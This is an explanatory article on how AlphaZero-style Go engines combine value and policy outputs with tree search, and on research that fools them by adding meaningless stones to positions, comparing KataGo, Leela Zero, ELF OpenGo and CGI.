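# Adversarial robustness of the value and policy outputs of AlphaZero-style game engines

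## How does an AlphaZero-style engine turn two network outputs into a move?

An AlphaZero-style engine plays a board game by combining a neural network with a look-ahead search, and it learns the game by playing against itself. The name comes from AlphaZero, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) gave AlphaZero only the rules of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, and it reached a superhuman level in all three within 24 hours of training.

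For any position, the network's value head estimates the chance of winning, and its policy head gives each legal move a probability. Adversarial robustness is the degree to which these outputs stay correct when someone has chosen the position or the opponent to make them go wrong. Strength in ordinary play is a poor guide to this robustness. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) found in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that KataGo, an open-source Go engine well above the level of human professionals, lost more than 97% of its games to an opponent that amateurs can beat.

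### The rules of Go that matter here

In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, normally 19 by 19. Stones stay where they are placed unless they are captured. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures the group and removes it from the board.

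A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is alive. It can't be captured, because the opponent would have to fill both eyes at once. A group is dead if its owner can no longer save it. A dead group may well stay on the board until the end, because the opponent gains little by using moves to capture it. Telling live groups from dead ones is a large part of the skill of Go, and misjudging one big group can decide the game.

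A player may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Under area scoring, each side then gets one point for every intersection its stones occupy or surround (the surrounded intersections are its territory). White, who moves second, receives extra points called komi, typically 7.5.

Computer Go differs from human Go in how it treats dead stones. Human players agree on which stones are dead after the last pass and remove them before counting. A program that plays millions of games against itself needs a scoring method that requires no agreement, so engine developers use the Tromp-Taylor rules, which count every stone still on the board as alive. An empty region belongs to a colour only if it touches no stones of the other colour. Suppose White has walled off 60 points with one dead black stone inside. Two human players would remove the stone and give White all 60 points. Under plain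 Tromp-Taylor rules, the 59 empty points touch both colours and belong to neither player, and Black gets a point for the stone, so White has to capture it before passing to score the area.

KataGo trains under a softened version that doesn't require players to capture stones inside territory that an algorithm can prove safe against any number of consecutive enemy moves. Players must still clear territory that is safe in practice but that the algorithm can't prove safe, and one of the attacks on KataGo depends on this requirement.

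### One network, two heads

DeepMind's AlphaGo used separate networks for choosing moves and evaluating positions. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, merged them into one. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al.) describes the design. A position first passes through a shared trunk of one convolutional layer and then 19 or 39 residual blocks, each of which computes a correction and adds it to its own input. The trunk's output then goes to two heads. The policy head has two layers and outputs 362 numbers, one for each of the 361 intersections and one for passing. The value head has three layers and outputs a single number *v* between −1 (certain loss) and +1 (certain win).

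The policy and value outputs share nearly all of their computation, in a trunk of 39 or 79 layers, depending on the version. The same team tested whether sharing helps by training four networks on identical games, one for each combination of shared or separate trunks and two kinds of layer. Sharing a trunk made move prediction slightly worse and value prediction better, and it raised playing strength by about 600 Elo points, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning three games in four. The team attributes the gain partly to more efficient computation but mostly to the trunk having to learn features that serve both purposes.

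In Go, (*v* + 1)/2 converts the value *v* into a win rate. In chess, the formula doesn't give an exact win rate, because AlphaZero's value is an expected result and draws count as 0. A value of 0 can mean an almost certain draw or a position that either side might win.

Each convolution combines a point with its immediate neighbours, so information about a distant part of the board arrives only after many layers. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, the paper that introduced KataGo, Wu (2019) added global pooling to shorten this path. At several places in the network, averages and maxima over the whole board feed back into the local calculation.

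The network's input includes recent history as well as the stones now on the board. AlphaGo Zero's network receives 17 planes, which are grids of zeros and ones. Eight mark the current player's stones now and at the seven preceding time steps, eight do the same for the opponent, and the last records whose turn it is. The history is needed because Go forbids repeating an earlier position, so the stones alone don't determine which moves are legal. KataGo's network receives the locations of the last five moves. Two boards with identical stones can therefore be different inputs and produce different outputs. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, concluded from their successful attacks that the policy often relies too heavily on the most recent move.

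### One step of the search

An engine can play without search by choosing the move with the highest policy probability. AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played this way and 5,185 with five seconds of search per move.

The search that makes this difference is Monte Carlo tree search. It grows a tree of future positions from the current one, the root, by repeating one step many times, and each repetition is a visit. For every move *a* in every position *s* of the tree, the engine stores three numbers:

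- *N*(*s*,*a*), the number of visits that have gone through the move;
- *Q*(*s*,*a*), the average of all values found below it;
- *P*(*s*,*a*), the prior, which is the policy head's probability for the move.

A step begins with selection. Starting at the root, the engine walks down the tree, and in each position it takes the move that maximises

$$Q(s,a) + c_{\text{puct}}\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

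This is the PUCT formula. The sum runs over all legal moves *b* in the position, so the square root grows with the total number of visits there. The constant *c*<sub>puct</sub> sets how much the search explores, and KataGo's original setting was 1.1. The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far, and the second favours moves with a high prior and few visits. When the opponent is to move, the search applies the same rule from the opponent's side.

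The walk ends when it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. The engine adds that position (expansion) and runs the network on it once (evaluation). The policy output supplies priors for the new position's moves, and the value output estimates who is winning. Older Monte Carlo programs, and AlphaGo, also played the game out quickly to the end from such a position. AlphaGo Zero dropped these playouts, so its estimate for a new position comes only from the value output unless the game is over there. Finally, the engine backs the estimate up along the path to the root, adding one to each *N* and updating each *Q*.

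The prior strongly affects how soon the search first visits a move. The timing also depends on the *Q* assigned to unvisited moves. AlphaGo Zero sets it to 0, while KataGo uses the value of the parent position minus 0.2 times the square root of the total prior of the moves already tried. Suppose a position has two legal moves and every evaluation so far has been the same. Under KataGo's rule, if the second move has a prior of 10%, the search first visits it after 16 visits to the other move. If its prior is 1%, that takes about 500 visits. The second move may be the only one that wins, but the value head cannot evaluate the resulting position until the search visits it.

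Published visit counts vary widely. AlphaGo Zero used 1,600 per move in self-play, and AlphaZero used 800. Lan and colleagues mostly attacked raw networks and used up to 50 visits in their main test of search. Wang and colleagues let KataGo use as many as 10 million.

When the search stops, the engine chooses by visit count, not by value. It plays move *a* with probability

$$\pi(a) = \frac{N(s,a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b N(s,b)^{1/\tau}}$$

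where the temperature τ controls the randomness. At τ = 1 the probabilities are proportional to the visits, which AlphaGo Zero used for the first 30 moves of each self-play game to get varied openings. As τ approaches 0, the engine always plays the most visited move.

The two outputs therefore affect the move by different routes. In a raw network the value head has no influence on the move at all: its estimate could be wildly wrong and the engine would play the same stone. An error in the policy goes straight onto the board. With search, the value matters through the visits that it attracts to a move or drives away, while the policy determines which moves receive visits early enough for their values to count. (Whether the search repairs errors of either kind depends on the number of visits and gets its own treatment later.)

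### What the training rewards

The engine produces its own training data. It plays both sides of a game, searching at every move, and stores each position *s* together with the search's visit distribution **π** and the final result *z*, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Training then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

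Here *v* is the value output and **p** is the vector of policy probabilities. The first term penalises the gap between the predicted and actual results. The second is a cross-entropy, smallest when **p** equals **π**, so it trains the policy head to predict where a search would spend its visits. The third, weighted by a small constant *c*, keeps the parameters small to limit overfitting. KataGo's loss has the same structure, but it treats the result as a win-or-loss classification and weights the first term by 1.5.

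Better network outputs improve the search, which produces better training targets for the next round. During self-play, the engine also mixes random noise into the priors at the root (25% noise and 75% policy in AlphaGo Zero and KataGo), so that the search occasionally tries moves to which the policy gives low probability.

The policy head gets more information from training than the value head. For each stored position, a search gives the policy head a whole distribution over moves. The value head gets only one win or loss per game, attached to every position in it, including those from before the losing mistake. Neighbouring positions look alike and share one result, so a network trained on many positions from each game can memorise games instead of learning to judge positions. According to *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), AlphaGo's developers addressed this by training the value network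 on 30 million positions, each from a separate game, although 150,000 games of about 200 moves would have supplied as many positions.

Wu argues that value learning benefits from many quick games and policy learning from deep searches. KataGo compromises by searching deeply on only a quarter of its turns (600 visits at first, later 1,000) and quickly on the rest, and it trains only on the deeply searched turns. It also has extra outputs that predict the final score and the eventual owner of each intersection. If one misjudged corner decided a game, the ownership target directs the correction to that corner, whereas the result alone doesn't show where the mistake was.

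Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023) point out in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* that the loss rewards the accuracy of *v* and **p** separately and has no term that keeps them consistent. The heads are connected indirectly, through the shared trunk and through the search, which uses values to generate the policy's targets. But a network can still assign a high probability to a winning move and predict a loss for the same position.

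### The engines

DeepMind never released AlphaZero, so most of the research uses open reimplementations, of which KataGo is the most important. Wu's original version overtook the best earlier open engine after training for 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors, using roughly a fiftieth of that engine's computation. KataGo is still being developed. Volunteers have contributed more than 106 million training games since November 2020, and its training site records a switch from convolutional networks to transformers, the architecture behind language models, in August and September 2026. The attacks by Wang and colleagues and by Lan and colleagues predate the switch, so their success rates were measured on the older convolutional networks.

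Leela Zero is an open-source reimplementation of AlphaGo Zero that volunteers trained over several years. KataGo's developers report that their 2019–2020 training run produced networks significantly stronger than Leela Zero's best official ones. ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication, was trained on 2,000 graphics processors for about two weeks and won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30. KataGo overtook it in 19 days. CGI comes from a research group in Taiwan. Lan and colleagues compared these four engines and found KataGo by far the strongest, winning more than 99% of its games against Leela Zero at 800 visits each. Leela Zero ranked second, followed by ELF OpenGo and CGI, which were about level. Leela Chess Zero, an offshoot of Leela Zero, applies the same method to chess.

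### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, without changing its meaning, so that a network that handled the original correctly now gets it wrong. An attacker with access to an image classifier can compute the gradient, which shows whether making each pixel a little brighter or darker would push the classifier towards an error, and then shift all the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. This method doesn't work on a Go board, because each intersection is empty, black or white, and a fractional change to a stone doesn't produce a legal position. Every added stone is also visible and might reverse the result of the game, in which case a different output would be correct. Attacks on text face a similar problem and usually solve it by swapping words for synonyms, such as replacing "terrible" with "awful", but stones have no equivalent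 substitutes. An attacker on Go therefore needs another way to test whether two positions mean the same thing, and has to look for the damaging change by trying combinations of stones. The engine's search makes this harder, because a position that misleads the raw network may stop working after a few dozen visits.

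## What counts as an adversarial position in Go, and how is one found?

Lan and colleagues use a stronger engine to check whether two positions are equivalent, and they use several shortcuts to avoid trying every combination of stones. Their opening example comes from a game AlphaGo Zero played against itself. Black is to move and can kill a group of white stones by playing at E1 (letters mark columns from the left, and numbers mark rows from the bottom). KataGo with 50 visits finds this move. The attack then adds one black and one white stone, at B19 and P1. B19 is on the opposite edge of the board and P1 is ten columns away from E1, and neither stone changes who is winning or where Black should play. Yet KataGo, at the same 50 visits, now plays E11, which saves four black stones but gives up the much larger gain at E1 and probably loses the game.

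The failure starts in the policy head, which after the change gives E1 such a low prior that 50 visits aren't enough for the search to establish how good the move is. Even the raw network still plays the capture at E1, though, if the latest move in the history is a white move nearby at E3.

### Three conditions

The definition compares a position *s* from a recorded game with an altered version *s*′. It has three conditions:

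1. *s*′ is very close to *s*. In the experiments they differ by at most two added stones.
2. *s*′ has the same meaning as *s*, and the verifier can confirm this.
3. The target handles *s* correctly and *s*′ wrongly, and the verifier can recognise the mistake.

The verifier has to be much weaker than the target, such as an amateur player. Some failures that researchers already knew about don't qualify. Engines assign a prior of almost zero to the solutions of some famous Go problems, but most people miss those solutions too. Engines also misread ladders, which are long chases where one side threatens capture at every move. But they misread them in ordinary positions, so the target was never correct on *s*.

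A person can't inspect hundreds of thousands of candidates, so Lan and colleagues designed automatic tests meant to select positions a person would accept, then showed people a sample of the results.

### Adding stones without changing the meaning

The attack appends two moves to the list of moves that produced a Go position, so the same player is still to move. In the one-stone attack, one of the two moves is a pass, so the board gains a single stone. In the two-stone attack, the board gains one black and one white stone. Neither attack removes or relocates a stone.

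Moving one stone can greatly change the value of a move, so closeness alone would be a poor guide to whether two positions should be evaluated alike. Chen, Deng and Paullada (2026), in *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente*, built 1,000 pairs of positions that differ only in the location of one stone, to test a language model that plays Go. In one position of each pair, a certain move threatens to capture a group, while in the other the relocated stone gives that group an extra liberty and removes the threat. By KataGo's estimate, the average win rate after the move is 48.0% when the threat exists and 4.6% when it doesn't.

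People can tell whether a slightly altered photograph still shows a cat, but in a complicated Go position they often can't tell who is ahead. Lan and colleagues give this job to the examiner, which is KataGo's 40-block network with 800 visits. *V*(*s*) is the examiner's win rate for the player to move, *Q*(*s*,*a*) is its win rate for that player after move *a*, and *v*(*s*) is the target's win rate. All three run from 0 to 1. Two positions count as equivalent if the same player is to move in both and

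$$|V(s)-V(s')|\le\eta_{\text{eq}}$$

With η<sub>eq</sub> at 0.1, a position that the examiner puts at 62% may end up anywhere between 52% and 72%.

The examiner runs on a neural network too, and the added stones may mislead it as well. Lan and colleagues reduce this risk with a hint. They take the examiner's best move in the original position, *e*, play it in the altered position and have the examiner evaluate the result, *T*(*s*′,*e*). The opponent is then to move, so the value for the original player is one minus the examiner's estimate. The higher of the two estimates becomes the new value:

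$$V(s')\leftarrow\max\bigl(V(s'),\;1-V(T(s',e))\bigr)$$

Suppose *e* is a capture that decides the game and *V*(*s*) is 0.95. On *s*′ the examiner misses the capture and returns 0.40. It then evaluates the position after the capture and gives the opponent only 0.06, so *V*(*s*′) becomes the larger of 0.40 and 1 − 0.06, which is 0.94. With this hint, KataGo can serve as the examiner even when it is also the target. But taking the maximum can only raise an estimate, so it helps when the examiner misses a good move for the player to move, but not when it misses the opponent's best reply. Lan and colleagues note that one could add further hints, including whole sequences of moves.

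A similar win rate before and after the change is still not something an amateur can check. Amateurs can, however, usually see when a single stone achieves nothing. The method therefore also requires each added stone *a* to be a meaningless move:

$$|V(s)-V(F(s,a))|\le\eta_{\text{eq}}$$

*F*(*s*,*a*) is the position after *a* and a pass by the other side, which keeps the turn unchanged. For a one-stone attack, this test is the same as the equivalence condition. For a two-stone attack it is stricter, because each stone has to pass separately. Otherwise a black stone that wins one corner and a white stone that wins another could cancel out in the win rate, and an amateur would struggle to compare the two boards.

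The last restriction limits the attack to points in settled territory, where KataGo's ownership prediction, which runs from −1 (White) to 1 (Black), is below −0.8 or above 0.8. A stone played there usually wastes a turn, because it either fills one's own territory or will die in the opponent's. Lan and colleagues observed that most meaningless moves are of this kind and that people verify them faster. When they dropped the restriction, two-stone attacks on KataGo's policy head succeeded in every game of four collections, compared with 80% to 100% of games under the restriction. The attack also had to query the examiner more often. They suggest this may be because stones outside settled territory more often change the real value of a position, in which case a shift in the target's output isn't an error.

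### When an attack succeeds

Three thresholds turn "same", "correct" and "wrong" into numbers:

| Threshold | Setting | Role |
|---|---|---|
| η<sub>eq</sub> | 0.1 | largest win-rate difference between equivalent positions |
| η<sub>correct</sub> | 0.15 | largest error with which the target still counts as correct on *s* |
| η<sub>adv</sub> | 0.5 or 0.7 in most tests | smallest error on *s*′ that counts as a success |

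Lan and colleagues tried several values for η<sub>eq</sub> and η<sub>correct</sub> and kept the pair that gave the most understandable results for people. (The choice of η<sub>adv</sub> has a large effect on the success rates, which a later section examines.)

A value attack succeeds if

$$|v(s)-V(s)|\le\eta_{\text{correct}}\quad\text{and}\quad|v(s')-V(s')|\ge\eta_{\text{adv}}$$

Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so two estimates that are more than 0.5 apart must be on opposite sides of 50%. When η<sub>adv</sub> is 0.5, a successful attack therefore makes the target predict the wrong winner. When it is 0.7, one engine gives the player to move at least a 70% chance of winning and the other gives at most 30%.

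For the policy head, it isn't enough that the target's preferred move changes, because a position often has several good moves. Chen and colleagues' pairs contain a clear case. When the threat to capture is real, the opponent has to answer it, and the first player can then take an important point elsewhere. That player can just as well take the important point immediately. KataGo gives the two moves average win rates of 48.0% and 52.9%, and an engine that switched from one to the other would have made no serious mistake. A policy attack has to show that the new move is costly. Let *a*<sub>*s*</sub> be the target's preferred move in *s* and *a*<sub>*s*′</sub> its preferred move in *s*′. Then

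$$|Q(s,a_s)-V(s)|\le\eta_{\text{correct}}\quad\text{and}\quad|Q(s',a_{s'})-V(s')|\ge\eta_{\text{adv}}$$

These conditions satisfy the examiner, but an amateur may still be unsure that the new move is bad. Lan and colleagues found that amateurs do much better when they see the old move next to it, and so they added two more requirements:

$$|Q(s',a_s)-V(s')|\le\eta_{\text{eq}}\quad\text{and}\quad|Q(s,a_{s'})-V(s)|\ge\eta_{\text{adv}}$$

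The old move must still be good after the change, and the new move must already have been bad before it. In the opening example, E1 is right on both boards and E11 is wrong on both. The published pseudocode is slightly looser than the paper's text, because it tests the old move on *s*′ against η<sub>correct</sub> instead of η<sub>eq</sub>. If the old move lost 12 percentage points on the altered board, the example would pass the pseudocode's test but fail the text's.

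The policy attack skips every position in which the player to move has a win rate below η<sub>adv</sub>, because a player with a 40% win rate, for example, can't lose 50 percentage points in one move. Policy attacks therefore only test whether an engine blunders in positions that are at least even (η<sub>adv</sub> = 0.5) or clearly favourable (η<sub>adv</sub> = 0.7).

### Searching a game backwards

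Running the examiner on every move and every altered position would take far too long. A game has about 300 positions with about 150 possible moves each, and the examiner uses 800 network evaluations per check, so labelling every move as meaningful or meaningless would take 36 million evaluations. After labelling, an average of about 600,000 altered positions per game remain, and checking them all would take another 480 million evaluations.

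The attack starts at the last position of a game and moves towards the first. At each position it does the following:

1. It skips the position if the target is already wrong there.
2. It lists the meaningless moves for both colours.
3. It adds the stones and runs the target on the result.
4. If the target's output has shifted far enough, it runs the examiner on the altered position and checks the full conditions.

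It first goes through the whole game with one added stone, and tries two only if that fails.

The backward order saves work in the second step. If a stone still gains something late in the game, it would usually have gained something one move earlier too, when the same area was at least as open. Lan and colleagues prove this under three assumptions: the order of the moves doesn't matter, the move actually played was the best one with or without the extra stone, and an extra stone never hurts its owner. Write *V*<sub>B</sub> for Black's win rate and mark the positions that contain an extra black stone with a prime. If the stone is meaningful after move *t*, then

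$$V_B(s_{t-1})=V_B(s_t)<V_B(s'_t)=V_B(s'_{t-1})$$

and so it is meaningful before that move as well. The two equalities hold because the best move leaves the win rate unchanged. The attack can carry the label "meaningful" back through the game without testing the move again.

These assumptions usually hold, but players make mistakes, and a player can kill their own group by filling one of its two eyes. The pseudocode checks for such exceptions by quickly evaluating each move at every position, and it runs the full examiner only when the result contradicts the label carried over from the later position.

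The larger saving comes from a filter in the fourth step. In a successful value attack, the target is at least η<sub>adv</sub> away from the examiner on *s*′, and the examiner's values for *s* and *s*′ are at most η<sub>eq</sub> apart. Write these two differences as

$$d=v(s')-V(s')\quad\text{and}\quad\delta=V(s)-V(s')$$

Subtracting δ from *d* leaves the gap between the target's value for *s*′ and the examiner's value for *s*, so the triangle inequality gives

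$$|v(s')-V(s)|=|d-\delta|\ge|d|-|\delta|\ge\eta_{\text{adv}}-\eta_{\text{eq}}$$

The left side contains the examiner's value for the original position, which is already known, and one quick evaluation by the target. If the difference is too small, the attack can't succeed, so the examiner doesn't need to evaluate *s*′.

With η<sub>adv</sub> at 0.7 and η<sub>eq</sub> at 0.1, the target's estimate for the altered position must differ from the examiner's value for the original by at least 0.6. Suppose the examiner gives the original position 0.90. If the target's estimate is 0.35, the difference is only 0.55, and the attack discards the altered position. This is safe because the examiner would value an equivalent position between 0.80 and 1, so the target's error would be at most 0.65, below the required 0.7. If the estimate is 0.25, the altered position passes the filter and the examiner evaluates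 it. If the examiner returns 0.97, the error is 0.72 and the attack has succeeded. If it returns 0.88, the error is only 0.63 and the search continues. The filter never rejects a real success, and Lan and colleagues report that it removes more than 99% of the candidates.

Policy attacks require that the new move was already bad on the original board *s*. This requirement also involves only *s*, so the attack checks it before running the examiner on *s*′.

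In the value attack on KataGo's raw network at 0.7, the target evaluated an average of 44,638 positions per game and the examiner only 299. With 800 visits per examiner call, the attack used about 284,000 network evaluations per game, while a brute-force search of the same positions would have needed 35.7 million. The reported speed-up is 125-fold for this attack and ranges from 14-fold to 232-fold across all engines and attack types.

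The search stops at its first success, and the whole game then counts as successfully attacked. Lan and colleagues justify this on the grounds that a single mistake can lose a game. Their success rate is therefore the share of games that contain at least one adversarial position among hundreds of thousands of candidates. Even when that rate is 90%, the chance that a randomly placed meaningless stone misleads the engine is far lower, judging by the 44,638 positions per game.

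### What amateurs could confirm

Lan and colleagues drew 100 examples at random from all their experiments and showed them to three amateurs, ranked 2 kyu, 3 dan and 5 dan. (Kyu ranks count down to 1 as a player improves, and dan ranks then count up, so the weakest of the three was two steps below the first dan rank.)

To test the second condition, the players looked at the original board and the added stones. For 90% of the examples, they quickly confirmed that the stones were meaningless. They came to accept the other 10% after thinking longer and discussing the positions. One difficult case was a white stone at J3 that captures a black stone at J2. White gains something from the capture, but not enough to affect the win rate, and the players had to count both sides' territory to see this.

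For the third condition, the players saw both boards together with the target's move on each. When the target was a raw network, they recognised every new move as a mistake that turned a win into a loss. When the target used search, they recognised only 70%. Lan and colleagues explain that search steers the engine away from plainly bad moves, so its remaining mistakes are subtler. In one of these, KataGo with 100 visits fails to save a group of white stones, and even when shown the correct move, the players had difficulty seeing that the group would die.

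According to the paper's abstract, 90% of the examples led to an obviously inferior move. In the body, however, 90% is the share of examples whose added stones were quickly recognisable as meaningless. The separate figures for mistakes, 100% for raw-network examples and 70% for search examples, are more informative. They would also average 90% if the sample had two raw-network examples for every search example, but the paper doesn't report the mix.

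The results support the claim that an amateur can recognise these mistakes once someone points them out. Neither figure measures the share of mistakes that a beginner would find alone, because all three players were experienced and saw the better move next to the worse one. The paper also mentions no control examples in which the engine's new move was fine.

Lan and colleagues also tested engines for another game, NoGo, using a program instead of a human as the verifier. NoGo uses Go's board and stones but forbids captures, and a player who has no legal move loses. On a 9-by-9 board, the examiner was an AlphaZero-style engine with 800 visits, and the target was the same engine's raw network. The verifier was an older kind of Monte Carlo program with 1,000 visits, which had lost all of its 1,000 games against the target. Lan and colleagues dropped the territory restriction, which has no equivalent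 in NoGo, and set η<sub>adv</sub> to 0.5. In 10 of 20 self-play games, they found a policy error that this much weaker program could identify. The average game had only about 10,000 candidates, and the filter made the search 307 times faster than brute force.

### When the examiner is wrong

In Go, every automatic test relies on KataGo's searched value. If the examiner and the target make the same mistake on *s*′, their estimates agree and the attack records no error, which makes the target look more robust than it is.

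Such blind spots exist, and more search doesn't reliably remove them. Wang and colleagues studied games that a 40-block KataGo network lost to their cyclic attack. At 4,096 visits, about five times as many as the examiner uses, KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before its ring-shaped group was captured. An examiner of this kind would therefore have approved those positions.

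Using a different engine to check positions wouldn't necessarily help. In the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, KataGo's author, posting as lightvector, reported that ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero also had great trouble with ring-shaped groups, although they were trained independently. The project website *Adversarial policies in Go* lists Sai, Golaxy and FineArt as also losing to cyclic attacks.

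The examiner can also create false successes. If it evaluates both *s* and *s*′ incorrectly, and the target makes the same error on *s* but evaluates *s*′ correctly, the method records the target's correct estimate as an error. The amateurs checked the mistakes in policy attacks, but for value attacks they checked only whether the added stones were meaningless.

Even so, a successful value attack reveals a real fault if the stones are in fact meaningless. With η<sub>adv</sub> at 0.7, the target's two estimates must differ by at least 0.7 − 0.1 − 0.15 = 0.45. Equivalent positions have the same value, so two estimates 45 percentage points apart cannot both be right. The examiner is needed only to decide which estimate is wrong.

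Win rates can also miss changes in a position's meaning, because a move in a lopsided position can gain or lose many points without putting the winner in doubt. Chen and colleagues, who use KataGo with 1,000 visits as their reference, found that 45.2% of the win rates in their training data were below 1% or above 99%. They therefore also compare the predicted margin of victory when they select positions. Lan and colleagues use win rates alone, and their search begins at the end of the game, where lopsided positions are common. The white stone at J3 passed their test even though it captured something. This weakens the claim that the altered position has the same meaning, but it is still an error for the target to switch its predicted winner.

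An engine can be tested without an examiner by comparing its evaluations of positions that the rules make equivalent. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr did this for chess in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023). Without pawns or castling rights, for example, rotating a chessboard changes nothing about the game. They generated 200,000 such positions and compared Leela Chess Zero's evaluations, at 400 visits, across rotations and reflections. On the engine's scale from −1 to 1, the evaluations differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of the positions and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. A search that evolved positions towards inconsistency found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling. These checks don't show which of the two evaluations is wrong, and they miss any mistake that the engine makes consistently. They also can't replace the examiner in Lan and colleagues' attack,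 because no symmetry of the board implies that a stone at B19 is irrelevant to a fight at E1.

An exact solution, where one exists, gives a true value to check the engine's output against. Grupen and colleagues used a game small enough to compute the true value of every position. Go on a full-sized board is far too large for that, but programs can prove results about single groups. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analysed solvers that prove that a group can live whatever the opponent does. The better solver solved 83 of 106 problems from a well-known collection within five minutes each. Each proof comes with a relevance zone, a set of points that contains everything the group needs to survive. Changing stones outside the zone is therefore proven not to affect whether the group lives, whereas Lan and colleagues' examiner can only estimate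 whether a change affects the result.

The proofs also expose errors in the solver's network. In one problem, the network's values were wrong for the first two moves of the winning sequences and correct only after the third. In two of the seven problems that Shih and colleagues studied closely, the solvers found a working answer that the book doesn't accept as correct, in one case because it leaves the group with less territory. A proof that a group lives doesn't establish who wins the game, whereas Lan and colleagues' thresholds all refer to the chance of winning.

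## Which is easier to fool, the value or the move choice, and in which engine?

Lan and colleagues attacked the raw networks of KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and CGI, using the same 99 games for each. Nineteen come from AlphaGo Zero's self-play training. Another 20 are between AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, an earlier DeepMind program, and 20 are AlphaGo Master's games against human champions. The other 40 come from the finals of two professional tournaments, the LG Cup and the Asian TV Cup.

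With η<sub>adv</sub> at 0.5, the attack succeeded in nearly every game:

| Engine | Value, one stone | Value, two stones | Positions tried | Policy, one stone | Policy, two stones | Positions tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo | 99% | 100% | 6,152 | 70% | 92% | 128,228 |
| Leela Zero | 90% | 98% | 37,533 | 92% | 97% | 17,218 |
| ELF OpenGo | 92% | 100% | 11,108 | 93% | 97% | 16,387 |
| CGI | 100% | 100% | 40 | 87% | 96% | 16,495 |

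The two-stone columns include the games in which one stone was enough. "Positions tried" is the average number of positions the target evaluated per game.

### Why the number of attempts matters

Three of the four value heads failed in 100% of games, so the success rates can't rank them. Rates this high are unsurprising when the attack has so many chances. Suppose that each altered position misleads the target with the same small probability *p*, independently of the others. A game with *n* altered positions then contains at least one success with probability

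$$1-(1-p)^n$$

The average game has about 600,000 altered positions. Suppose one in 200,000 of them misleads one engine and one in 20,000 misleads another. The attack then succeeds in 95% of games against the first engine and in practically all games against the second. The success rates differ by only five percentage points, although the first engine is ten times as robust. The number of attempts shows the difference much better, because the attack makes about 190,000 per game against the first engine and 20,000 against the second.

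Attacks on the value heads of CGI and ELF OpenGo both had a 100% success rate, but they took an average of 40 attempts against CGI and about 11,000 against ELF OpenGo.

Fluri and colleagues counted failures per position for Leela Chess Zero, using 400,000 positions from recorded chess games. When a player has only one legal move, making that move shouldn't change the evaluation. At 400 visits, it changed by more than 0.5 (on a scale from −1 to 1) in about 0.01% of cases, or one in 10,000. This is close to ELF OpenGo's one success in 11,108 attempts, although the chess engine was searching and the positions were unaltered.

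The attempt counts are also imperfect because the attack starts at the end of each game, so they partly measure how close to the end the first error lies. This probably matters a lot for CGI. Spread over roughly 300 board positions, 600,000 two-stone combinations come to about 2,000 per position, which implies some 45 possible points for each colour, or about 90 single stones. That is more than twice CGI's count of 40, so its value head must usually have failed on the first board or two that the attack examined, when the game was almost over. The count therefore reveals little about how CGI evaluates the middle of a game, which may explain how an engine with such a low count can still play about as well as ELF OpenGo.

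A few difficult games can also dominate an average. If the roughly two games in which the value attack on Leela Zero failed were of average size, they could account for 12,000 of the attack's 37,533 attempts. At η<sub>adv</sub> = 0.7, AlphaGo Master's games against humans made up a fifth of the sample but accounted for three quarters of the attempts on the value heads.

### The weaker output differs between engines

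Lan and colleagues conclude that the policy is generally harder to attack than the value. The difference is clear in KataGo, where fooling the policy head took 21 times as many attempts as fooling the value head, and in CGI, where the ratio is about 400. It is small in ELF OpenGo, where the policy head took 1.5 times as many attempts and the one-stone success rates are 93% and 92%. Leela Zero is an exception, because its policy head failed after fewer than half as many attempts as its value head, and slightly more of its games contained a one-stone policy error than a one-stone value error.

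The policy attack also has stricter conditions, which many positions can't meet. If one side is so far ahead that almost any move wins, no change in the preferred move will count as an error. Some of the policy heads' apparent robustness may come from this stricter test. But all four engines were tested the same way, so strictness alone doesn't explain why the value is easier to fool than the move choice in KataGo but not in Leela Zero.

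### Do stronger engines resist better?

Lan and colleagues rank KataGo's policy as by far the most robust, followed by Leela Zero's, with ELF OpenGo's and CGI's about equal. This matches their ranking of the engines' playing strength. For value robustness, they rank Leela Zero first, then ELF OpenGo, KataGo and CGI, and they report the same order at η<sub>adv</sub> = 0.7. They note that this order doesn't match playing strength but don't explain why.

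KataGo's policy was by far the most robust. One stone was enough to fool it in 70% of games, compared with 87% to 93% for the other engines, and the attack needed more than seven times as many attempts. The order of the other three is much less certain. Their attempt counts are within about 5% of each other, and ranking by one-stone success rate would put CGI second, ahead of Leela Zero, but by only five games out of 99, which could easily be chance. At this threshold, the strongest engine had the most robust policy, but the data don't establish a trend across all four.

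The ranking of playing strength is also open to question. Wu, Wei and Wu (2020), in *Accelerating and Improving AlphaZero Using Population Based Training*, started from a CGI network that won 47% of its games against ELF OpenGo. They trained 16 copies, repeatedly replacing the weakest and adjusting the training settings, and raised the win rate to 74%. Lan and colleagues cite this work for CGI but rate CGI and ELF OpenGo as equal, which fits the 47% network better. Wu and colleagues also warn that strength isn't a single scale, since A may beat B and B beat C while C beats A. In their tournament of eight networks on a 9-by-9 board, every network was losing to at least one other at some stages.

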